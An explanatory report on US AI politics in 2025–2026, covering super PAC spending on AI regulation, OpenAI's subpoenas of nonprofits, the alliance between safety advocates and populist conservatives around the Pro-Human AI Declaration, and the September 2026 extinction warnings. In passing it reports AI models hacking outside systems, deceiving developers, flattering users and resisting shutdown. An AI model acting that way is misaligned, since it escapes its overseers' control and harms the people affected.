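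That affiliate helps explain why figures for the network's money differ so much. NOTUS (2026) reported the network's own total of $125 million for the second half of 2025, which included nonprofit groups. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the super PACs' filings for the same period at $50.8 million. By April 2026 the network was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but in December Citation Needed's tracker still showed only $80.8 million in filings.

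About $75 million of that came from four people. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The Brockmans had promised $50 million. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Hashim attributes the loss of the other $25 million to a backlash among OpenAI's staff.

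Meta ran a separate operation with four committees. Two of them, with about $45 million and $20 million, were still dormant in June 2026, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The other two worked on state races in Texas and Illinois. Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million in total.

Some of Trump's allies disliked that AI money was also going to Democrats. In March 2026 Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, announced the Innovation Council, which planned to spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda. Sacks quickly endorsed it. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group in federal or state records. A video the group had posted on YouTube had 15 views. As a nonprofit, the group could have spent money on other advocacy without having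 to disclose it yet, but there is little sign that the $100 million reached the primaries.

### Anthropic and the case for regulation

The Public First network formed to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Both get most of their money from a nonprofit, Public First Action, which said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Public First Action's position on preemption is similar to ARI's. It wants federal rules but would leave state laws in force until the federal ones are strong enough to replace them.

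| Group | Sum claimed or planned | Raised by super PACs, from filings | Spent for or against candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $140 million | $80.8 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First | $80 million | $29.7 million | $26.4 million |
| Innovation Council | $100 million | None found | None found by June 2026 |

The filed figures for Public First combine three pages of Transformer's campaign finance tracker (*Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*) and exclude transfers among the three committees.

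Anthropic is the only publicly known large donor to Public First Action. It has given $40 million, according to Koltai (2026) in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for Bellingcat. This led to the objection that one AI company was paying for the case for regulating AI. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes critics' suspicion that Anthropic is promoting policies that would help its own business. Leading the Future made a similar complaint, blaming "Anthropic and its allies" for starting the spending war (The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). The objection resembles Andreessen's old argument about bootleggers.

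The objection is partly right, since laws like SB 53 require little that Anthropic was not already doing. Publicly named individuals gave about $3.9 million to the network's lead committee, and roughly four fifths of that came from Anthropic employees, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. But the committee also received $500,000 from someone at the University of California and $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee. Many of these donors probably believe the danger is real and would also profit if Anthropic did well, so their donations don't show which motive matters more.

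Anthropic's corporate gifts complicate the charge further, because the company has barred the use of its money to influence federal elections. Public First Action has nonetheless passed about $24 million to its super PACs. If it kept to Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, nearly all of them unknown. Anthropic's gifts could still have helped indirectly by paying for the nonprofit's other work. This secrecy is awkward for a movement that asks AI companies to be more open, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, though sympathetic to AI safety, criticises it.

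The network could also end up opposing the ethics camp's natural allies. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in a North Carolina Democratic primary against Nida Allam, whom Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed. Allam lost by just over 1,000 votes. *We have a plan to expose the dark-money tricks upending our elections* (2026), a fundraising appeal that the British peace group Salisbury CND reposted, claims that AI money almost surely decided the race. That is plausible given the small margin, but many other things could also have moved 1,000 votes.

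### Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for a safe Manhattan seat in Congress.

In an early advertisement, Leading the Future's side warned that laws like Bores's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). It then turned to his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Think Big had spent $326,000 on that advertisement by the time City & State (2026) covered it in January. Bores, who says he left Palantir because of its work for ICE, sent the committee a cease-and-desist letter alleging false statements. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among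 Leading the Future's donors.

Neither attack required arguing about whether AI was dangerous. The Palantir advertisement focused on surveillance and immigration enforcement, which matter far more to the ethics camp than to investors who want fewer rules. A network that opposed AI regulation was using the ethics camp's concerns to try to defeat a candidate the safety camp supported.

Bores's supporters started slowly. In February, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $450,000, when the other side had already spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* shows that the committee had spent $3 million on him by 4 June. Its final total was $15 million, so about four fifths of the money went out in the last three weeks. Smaller committees brought the total supporting Bores to around $19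 million, against a little over $8 million opposing him. Employees of AI companies also gave directly to his campaign, including OpenAI staff, who made 21 contributions worth $57,500 while their company's president was funding the attacks on him.

Bores lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher told both companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He then promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, and by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

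It is hard to say what this money achieved, because Lasher was the favourite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. The technology lobbyist Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to show other politicians what will happen to them if they regulate AI. Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other legislators (Newsday (2026)). Some were evidently not deterred, since Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month, but there is no way to count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

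### What the committees got in November

After New York, the networks became much more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election records for The Intercept, reports that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, about two fifths of it into the Bores race. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Leading the Future spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) also cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres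 in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The committees won many safe seats, but their money probably made little difference there. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side supported by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. Much of that money came from the crypto industry, though, and Democrats won control of Congress that night, which would have hurt anyone who had spent heavily on Republicans. So although AI money couldn't reliably save a candidate, we can't conclude from these results that voters rejected candidates because of their positions on AI regulation.

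Koltai studied more than 300 online advertising campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI, so voters often had no way of knowing it was at stake. Leading the Future's committees praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "MAGA" and a Republican in Texas for being a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also adjusted their message about Trump to suit the audience. The ads may have avoided AI because few voters saw it as a priority. In one survey of more than 6,000 people, it ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. As a result, tens of millions of dollars in spending produced little public argument about either discrimination or extinction.

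Groups closer to the ethics camp had no comparable super PAC and mostly responded by tracking political spending. Demand Progress launched a website to follow Leading the Future's spending (Common Dreams). The Tech Oversight Project's *Election 2026* followed 17 AI committees and described their agenda as a threat to jobs, children's safety, the environment and civil rights. This division of labour suited both camps when the target was Leading the Future, but it suited them less when the money came from safety donors, because opponents of corporate power have reason to distrust that money too.

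### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had also put pressure on its critics through the courts. Elon Musk had sued over its plan to become a more conventional business, and as part of that litigation OpenAI subpoenaed documents from nonprofit organisations during 2025. NBC News found in October that at least seven had received subpoenas.

Four of the seven had clear links to AI safety: the Future of Life Institute, Encode, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies' promises. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity had formed to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The other two were Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses, and the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity that wanted OpenAI's charitable assets protected. The ethics camp's best-known research institutes, AI Now and DAIR, were not among the seven.

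OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its opponents. It had some reason to ask Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case. But Encode's Nathan Calvin said OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about California's SB 53, which had no obvious connection to Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, described a request covering his contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

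The groups that received subpoenas had opposed OpenAI's restructuring or its lobbying, and their views on which AI harms matter most seem to have had little to do with why they were subpoenaed. The subpoenas gave safety groups and older critics of corporate power a shared grievance. Small organisations suffered most, because answering a subpoena requires lawyers whatever the merits of the request.

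### Separate donors

The two camps had for years drawn their charitable funding from different sources. Much of the safety camp's money comes from a few technology fortunes. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), mainly distributes the wealth of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies largely on Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants that year, most of them related to AI. The Future of Life Institute still benefits from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, then worth about $665 million, from the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

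The ethics camp depends more on long-established foundations. Gebru started DAIR with $3.7 million from funders including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. In October 2025, ten foundations, among them Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, more than the combined $74 million from the two safety sources above.

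The comparison is rough, however, and probably overstates the ethics camp's relative funding. Humanity AI also covers education, culture and democracy, so much of its money will go to organisations that belong to neither camp, and Coefficient Giving's call was only part of its spending on AI. Safety donors may soon have far more to give, since Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, although they haven't committed all of it to AI safety.

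Fairness research also had federal funding, which Trump could cut. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, had run a $20 million programme with Amazon on fairness in AI. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that it considered out of line with its priorities, naming DEI and misinformation as examples, and within weeks it had cancelled more than 1,000. Courts later restored some of them. I found no good count of how many of the cancelled grants concerned algorithmic fairness, but a proposal to study bias against a protected group was clearly at greater risk than one on whether a model deceives its developers.

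The two camps' donors overlap somewhat. The Omidyar Network has funded Encode, and groups like it that span both camps' concerns can apply to both sets of funders. Most organisations, though, do not compete with the other camp for grants. The camps compete more for legislators' time and for control of the public case for regulation, where the safety camp's access to super PAC money gives it an advantage. Researchers who lost federal grants for fairness work in 2025 did not lose them to the safety camp, but they would have struggled to replace the money from its donors.

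## Why did safety advocates seek out populist conservatives, and what do critics object to?

Safety advocates sought out populist conservatives, the part of the American right that distrusts large technology companies, because they could supply voters whom a Republican White House was afraid of losing. The safety camp's super PACs could buy advertisements for Republican candidates but could not supply those voters. Steve Bannon hosts the populists' most influential podcast, "War Room", and had already urged his listeners to call senators about the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. From the autumn of 2025, safety organisations tried to turn that occasional help into a lasting alliance.

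### Why look to the right?

Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2025 and 2026, so an advocate who could persuade only Democrats had little hope of changing federal policy. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, is one of the few people comfortable in both the safety community and the conservative movement. In the comments on *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he argued that safety advocates could fight accelerationists such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen by working with conservatives who already wanted AI regulation. He granted that few people in the safety community supported Trump, and he thought many had never tried to reach the right because they assumed Trump's supporters were too stupid to follow the arguments.

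Safety advocates also had reason to fear becoming a partisan cause, since a cause supported by only one party can lose most of its gains at an election. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, blamed the money going to opposing AI camps for polarising the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it.

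Safety advocates also couldn't count on public fear of extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told the same newspaper that people ranked existential risk lowest among their possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and effects on human relationships. Advocates who wanted a popular movement needed partners who cared about the other concerns.

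The National Conservatism conference in Washington in early September 2025 suggested that safety advocates could find partners among populist conservatives. Senator Josh Hawley warned that AI would put millions of Americans out of work and make powerful people more powerful. According to his office, he declared that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to exceed human limits. Rachel Bovard, an organiser, opened the conference by ruling out any "transhuman conservatism", according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. Steve Bannon compared AI's possible downside to "a bottomless pit". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, even proposed working with labour unions because they had long experience of confronting new technology.

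Miller also spoke there and wanted conservatives to treat AI developers "as betrayers of our species". He later confronted Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who had compared tech founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry shared virtually no beliefs with national conservatives.

The speakers agreed more on whom to oppose than on why. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Transformer that the right's unease was really about "man's place in the cosmos". Many evangelicals believe that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Someone who believes this can oppose superintelligence without accepting any technical argument about losing control of it. That made religious conservatives easier partners for the safety camp than many ethics researchers, who consider superintelligence a fantasy. Hawley, though, sounded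 closer to the ethics camp on jobs and corporate power. None of these speakers mentioned discrimination in their reported remarks.

### From one sentence to 33 principles

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported on the odd mixture of signatories. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. More than 50,000 people eventually signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

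The statement called for a longer halt to a narrower activity than the 2023 letter, which had asked for a six-month pause. It left existing chatbots alone but could block superintelligence indefinitely. It did not define how much agreement counts as consensus or who would judge it, which probably made it easier to sign. It offered the ethics camp very little. The Future of Life Institute was clearly pleased with the political mix of signatories, and its newsletter asked who would have predicted Bannon and Rice signing the same letter.

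The institute next tried to get such people to agree on a whole programme. It gathered about 90 of them in a New Orleans hotel, probably on 26–28 January 2026, the dates given in the organisers' event programme, *Keep The Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, placed the meeting in early January. Max Tegmark had invited the guests, who did not know who else was coming until they walked in.

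Nobody from the AI industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that corporate interests tended to dominate such meetings because of their size and funding. Excluding the industry was a sharp break for the institute, whose 2017 principles for AI research Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed. Anthony Aguirre, now its president, said that former colleagues ran companies racing one another to build general AI, and that the US government, the only body able to restrain them, was backing them instead.

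The programme listed more civil rights and privacy specialists than the later publicity would suggest. They included the founder of TechEquity, the director of AI and human rights at the privacy organisation EPIC, and the head of analytics at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose team works on algorithmic justice. They were to meet Joe Allen of "War Room", two researchers from the Heritage Foundation, and Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. The entry for Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress included a plea for peace between the ethics and safety camps, stating that everyone worried about AI was on the same side and that the tension was "counterproductive for both sides".

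Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped draft the text. She told Nguyen that she joined because her union could press lawmakers only so hard on child safety by itself. Lawmakers would be more nervous, she said, if other unions, religious organisations and some allies from the opposite party made the same demand.

### What is in the declaration?

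The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved even its least popular position. The declaration does not attribute its principles to particular groups, but they can be roughly sorted by the causes each group had campaigned for.

| Closest to | Main principles |
|---|---|
| Safety camp | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support; off-switches; no systems that replicate themselves or resist shutdown; outside review before companies develop highly autonomous systems |
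| Ethics camp and other critics of corporate power | No monopolies; shared prosperity; personal control over data; no undue company influence on regulation; an explanation of who and what caused a harm |
| Religious and family conservatives | Protection for family, faith and local community; religious liberty; no legal personhood for AI |
| Several groups | Child protection; labels on AI-generated content; legal liability for developers and deployers; independent safety standards |

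The safety camp got the declaration's most drastic items. The principle on superintelligence repeats the October statement almost word for word. Another would forbid companies to design AI that improves itself autonomously, which leading laboratories are openly trying to build. The declaration is less specific on weapons. Allen told Nguyen that participants readily agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the only weapons the declaration mentions are weapons of mass destruction. A drone that picks its own targets would fall under the general principles on human control.

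The 33 principles mention neither discrimination nor civil rights. A supplement by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a body linked to the union federation, warns of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and asks for protection of workers' civil rights. *Keep the Future Human*, Richardson's account of the conference for the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes a discussion among participants that covered people affected by algorithmic decisions on employment and lending. Perhaps the drafters left out discrimination and civil rights because conservatives who reject disparate-impact law would have refused to sign.

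Some of the principles could still help a victim of biased software. If a bank's program refused a loan to a Black applicant, then under the declaration the applicant should be able to find out why, and the bank could not escape liability by blaming the program. But people could sign the declaration and still disagree about whether it counts as a harm when a program rejects Black applicants more often than white ones without anyone intending it. That question was central to both Trump's order against disparate impact and the dispute over Colorado's 2024 law.

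### Who signed, and who did not?

The declaration has been signed by 908 individuals and 313 organisations, according to its running count. The individuals include Bannon, Beck, Rice, Ralph Nader, Yoshua Bengio and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, also signed, although the organisers had kept companies out of the drafting. The total for organisations is less impressive than it looks, because the list published with Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes a travel business and a Christian school, and several names appear on it twice.

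Some of the signatories make it hard to describe the alliance as just the safety camp plus the right. One is Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and is one of the best-known critics of corporate power in AI. Public Citizen also signed, and three months later it was fighting the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act. TechEquity, the Tech Oversight Project and Hickok's centre signed too.

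The list of organisations does not include AI Now itself, DAIR (the institute Timnit Gebru founded), the ACLU, EPIC or the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The Heritage Foundation sent people to New Orleans but is not listed either, so taking part evidently did not commit an organisation to the result. A missing name is only weak evidence of disagreement. Still, it fits the text they were asked to endorse that the signatories from the ethics side tend to be groups that campaign against corporate power, and that many of the main defenders of civil rights law did not sign.

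### How much does the poll prove?

To show that the principles had public support, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. Its main question paired two opposing statements. In the first, AI serves people, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies answer for harm. In the second, AI moves fast, government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%, and Trump voters preferred it by 73% to 14%.

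The Future of Life Institute reports a margin of error of 4.7 points. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1 points, and the difference probably comes from weighting the answers to match the electorate. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 440 people (1,004 × (3.1 / 4.7)²), which is still enough to establish a 70-point lead.

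The wording is a bigger problem. A voter who cared only about protecting children had to choose a statement that also covered privacy, liability and the concentration of power. As the institute summarises it, the opposing statement did not mention medical cures, new jobs or competition with China, the benefits accelerationists promise, so respondents did not have to weigh these against regulation. On a separate question, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists consider it safe and the public supports it, and 9% disagreed, but this doesn't show whether people would still agree after hearing the case against a ban.

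So the poll is good evidence that "fast and lightly regulated" is an unpopular description of AI policy, including among Trump's voters. It offers little evidence of public support for any particular law, and it cannot show that the issue would change anyone's vote. The published results also include no question about discrimination.

### Florida and Humans First

The institute launched an advertising campaign in February with a budget of up to $8 million. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first states as Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. On 9 March the institute announced a partnership with Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor. DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with the institute on a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI, especially from companion chatbots.

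The Center for AI Safety, another safety organisation, incubated a membership movement called Humans First and lent it money, which the group planned to repay from donations, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Humans First drew its staff from both political extremes. Allen left Bannon's podcast to help start it. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, led its work with conservatives, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner, led its work with the left.

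In March 2026 Humans First held town halls in Florida and then in a Manhattan church, where a reporter for Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, found a mostly liberal audience worried about jobs, children and flattering chatbots. The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies and their largest investors. Their list included Anthropic, the biggest known donor to the safety camp's super PAC network, so the group's main campaign conflicted with the camp's own election spending. The organisers stressed that they were nonpartisan, but The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) later described Humans First as a conservative group chaired by Kremer.

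### The scholars' objections

Ethics scholars have attacked the belief behind the alliance more than the choice of partners. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who had both criticised extinction warnings since 2023, watched a panel with the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal on their podcast in May 2026. On the panel, Tegmark praised what he calls the "Bernie to Bannon coalition", after Senator Bernie Sanders. Maréchal accepts that people across the political spectrum would dislike a superintelligence taking over. "But it's not happening," she adds, "because it's made up, right?" (Bender and Hanna, 2026, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*).

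Hanna objected that the panellists gave the illusion of challenging the technology industry while showing no concern about its influence over a government that was undermining democracy. Maréchal also warned against the fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", though she was referring to progressives who ally themselves with effective altruists, not to Bannon.

Tegmark answered on the panel that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence is a real and urgent danger, which is why such unlikely people oppose it together. The two sides can't settle their argument about the alliance without settling whether he is right about the danger. Later in 2026 OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, which makes it harder to treat loss of control as pure invention, though a break-in is far from human extinction. Hanna's point about power holds whether or not the danger is real, because a coalition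 could prevent superintelligence and still leave the same few companies, with the same allies in government, in charge of everything else.

Maréchal (2026) came closer to objecting to the right itself in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, an essay she published on the day of the podcast. She complains that too many technology policy professionals carry on as usual and judge proposals "independently of the broader context" of Trump's presidency. Applied to the declaration, her argument would mean that a sensible rule on chatbots is not enough reason to work with people who support an authoritarian project.

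Critics worry that an alliance makes the far right respectable, and the worry is a serious one in this case. Bannon went to prison for refusing to testify about Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Kremer helped organise the rally on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol, although she did not go to the Capitol herself. When their names appear beside those of Nobel laureates and union presidents, they look like ordinary participants in a policy debate.

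Javorsky told Nguyen she had repeatedly heard in New Orleans that people would not "have the luxury" of debating their other disagreements if they got AI wrong. McCoy made the same case at the town hall, saying that he had worked with people he agreed with on almost nothing else. The strength of this reply depends on how likely and how close a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 20% may reasonably share a platform with almost anyone who helps to reduce it, but for someone who puts it near zero, the alliance damages democratic norms for no benefit.

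### The journalist's objections

The Spitfire reporter raised two practical problems that the scholars mostly passed over. One is that even if Democrats supplied the votes for a bill to protect children, Trump's officials would enforce a federal law and DeSantis's officials a Florida one. The reporter argued that such politicians had already shown who benefits and who suffers when they gain power. The reporter's example was Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, who had strongly implied that the bill would keep children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read online. A Humans First organiser had cited Blackburn's proposed federal AI framework as a good example of holding the industry accountable.

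The declaration contains a partial answer. Its principles include freedom of speech and association, and AI free from "authoritarian interests", but principles cannot control officials. Its liability provisions are more useful here because they could let injured people sue companies themselves, without waiting for an attorney general who may not care about them.

The reporter also objected that child-safety rules can bring surveillance. DeSantis's proposed Florida AI Bill of Rights would have stopped children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's permission. To know who is a child, a company has to check everyone's age, often by collecting identity documents, and hackers have already stolen such data. Nearly everyone at the Manhattan town hall raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance, but the organisers were supporting a bill that would probably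 require more of it.

Allen dismissed the backlash against age checks when the reporter asked about it. Hawley had defended them more fully at the 2025 conference, comparing age verification for chatbots to the rules that keep children from driving or drinking. But the comparison does not address privacy advocates' fear that identity data will be stored, since a shop assistant who checks a driving licence does not normally keep a copy. The privacy objection is strong against bans on accounts for minors, but much weaker against the declaration's demands that companies test chatbots for encouraging suicide and avoid addictive designs, because both measures could protect users of every age without identifying them.

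### Doubts among allies and attacks from the right

Some signatories seem to think the declaration's broad wording might hide disagreements that will break the coalition later. The Project Liberty Institute signed in support of its "animating vision" but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorsed the "spirit" of the principles and then added eight policies of its own, including stronger rights to collective bargaining, which many conservative signatories would presumably oppose. The organisers respond that a coalition has to start somewhere. Weingarten called the declaration a mission statement, and Allen hoped it would inspire a movement that nobody could engineer.

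A commenter called dr_s, replying to Miller under *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, doubted that the right would stay in the coalition. dr_s argued that many of the complaints at the conference were essentially about AI models disagreeing with conservatives, and that a company could satisfy those critics with a reactionary chatbot that was no safer than any other. The commenter also thought the alliance had "a single point of failure" because Trump's movement was loyal to him above any principle.

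Miller answered by asking how many of Trump's supporters dr_s had talked to about AI. Later events have supported Miller better than that reply did. Trump backed the AI industry throughout 2026, and Bannon, Allen and Kremer went on opposing it. Allen told the Spitfire reporter that he did not support Trump for his AI policy and that the issue was splitting the movement. But all three are activists and broadcasters. Republican legislators are a harder test of whether Trump's supporters will break with him on AI, because they risk a primary challenge if they defy him.

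Allies of the accelerationists attacked the alliance from the opposite direction. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel called Humans First a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists had built to bring censorship to the right under another name. He reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated Humans First, and that the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Sacks shared the article during the Manhattan town hall, in a post that got more than 21 million views, and Musk called it troubling.

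Allen told NBC News that nobody had recruited him as a front and that he had worked on the subject for years. The Center for AI Safety replied that AI safety would be better off with less influence from effective altruism. Schachtel was right that professional safety advocates started Humans First, as its organisers admit, and it is fair to ask who pays for a movement that claims to speak for ordinary people. Schachtel's censorship charge is much weaker, because he cites no Humans First proposal to restrict political opinions. He also concedes that Bannon and Beck may have reached their views on their own. He writes that the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them," which is true of most political coalitions.

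### What has the alliance achieved?

The populists had their clearest success, helping to defeat the 2025 moratorium, before the alliance had an organisation. Humans First did not yet exist, and the superintelligence statement came almost four months later.

Later efforts to persuade Trump himself mostly failed. He signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws even though hard-right podcasters who rarely criticise him had campaigned against it while he was preparing it, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*.

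In May 2026 Humans First organised a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they compared AI to aviation and nuclear systems and asked him to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. The letter put the safety camp's programme in patriotic language, and its demands were stricter than any frontier law a state had passed. Two weeks later Trump signed order 14409, which left early government access to models voluntary. The letter may have helped keep the subject alive in the White House after Mythos, but the signatories did not get compulsory approval.

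The alliance with conservatives has also achieved little in the states, though it should help most where Republicans govern. Florida's senate passed the AI Bill of Rights, but in March the House speaker, Daniel Perez, said his chamber would not vote on it, even after Kremer led a group to his office. Utah's Republican frontier bill also failed. The three states that enacted frontier-safety laws all had Democratic governors, and Bannon's audience had little to do with those laws passing. DeSantis's partnership with the Future of Life Institute promised a training course and a reporting form, which may help some families but impose no new duties on AI companies.

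The alliance has the most leverage in votes on preemption. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Toscano said the president's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser's interests were at odds with those of the Republican base. When the party has a narrow majority, a few Republican senators who fear that base can block a bill. Passing a law is harder because it usually takes 60 votes in the Senate and agreement on a text that settles who enforces the law and whom it protects.

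## Did the extinction warnings of September 2026 unite or divide the camps?

Safety advocates had spent a year making their case to the populist right. In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, brought that case to a far larger audience when he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

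### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Coxon claimed that no other human activity was as dangerous as what these companies were doing. He also claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, even if executives speak more mildly to the press. He had better evidence for the claim about beliefs, because he had worked among them for about three years.

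Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Ball's essay in the British magazine Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The Pentagon rejected the warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

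Accelerationists responded mainly by questioning where the warning came from. Basu reports that the hosts of "All-In", a podcast run by technology investors including David Sacks, spent much of their next episode describing the backlash against the AI companies as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Three days after that episode, on 14 September, Trump telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the podcast's summit in Los Angeles and put him on speaker. Trump promised the crowd that neither robots nor AI would take over, then said, "The whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He also said that efforts to slow AI down were politically motivated or a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

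Sacks backed Trump two days later. He called the panic a political ploy and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

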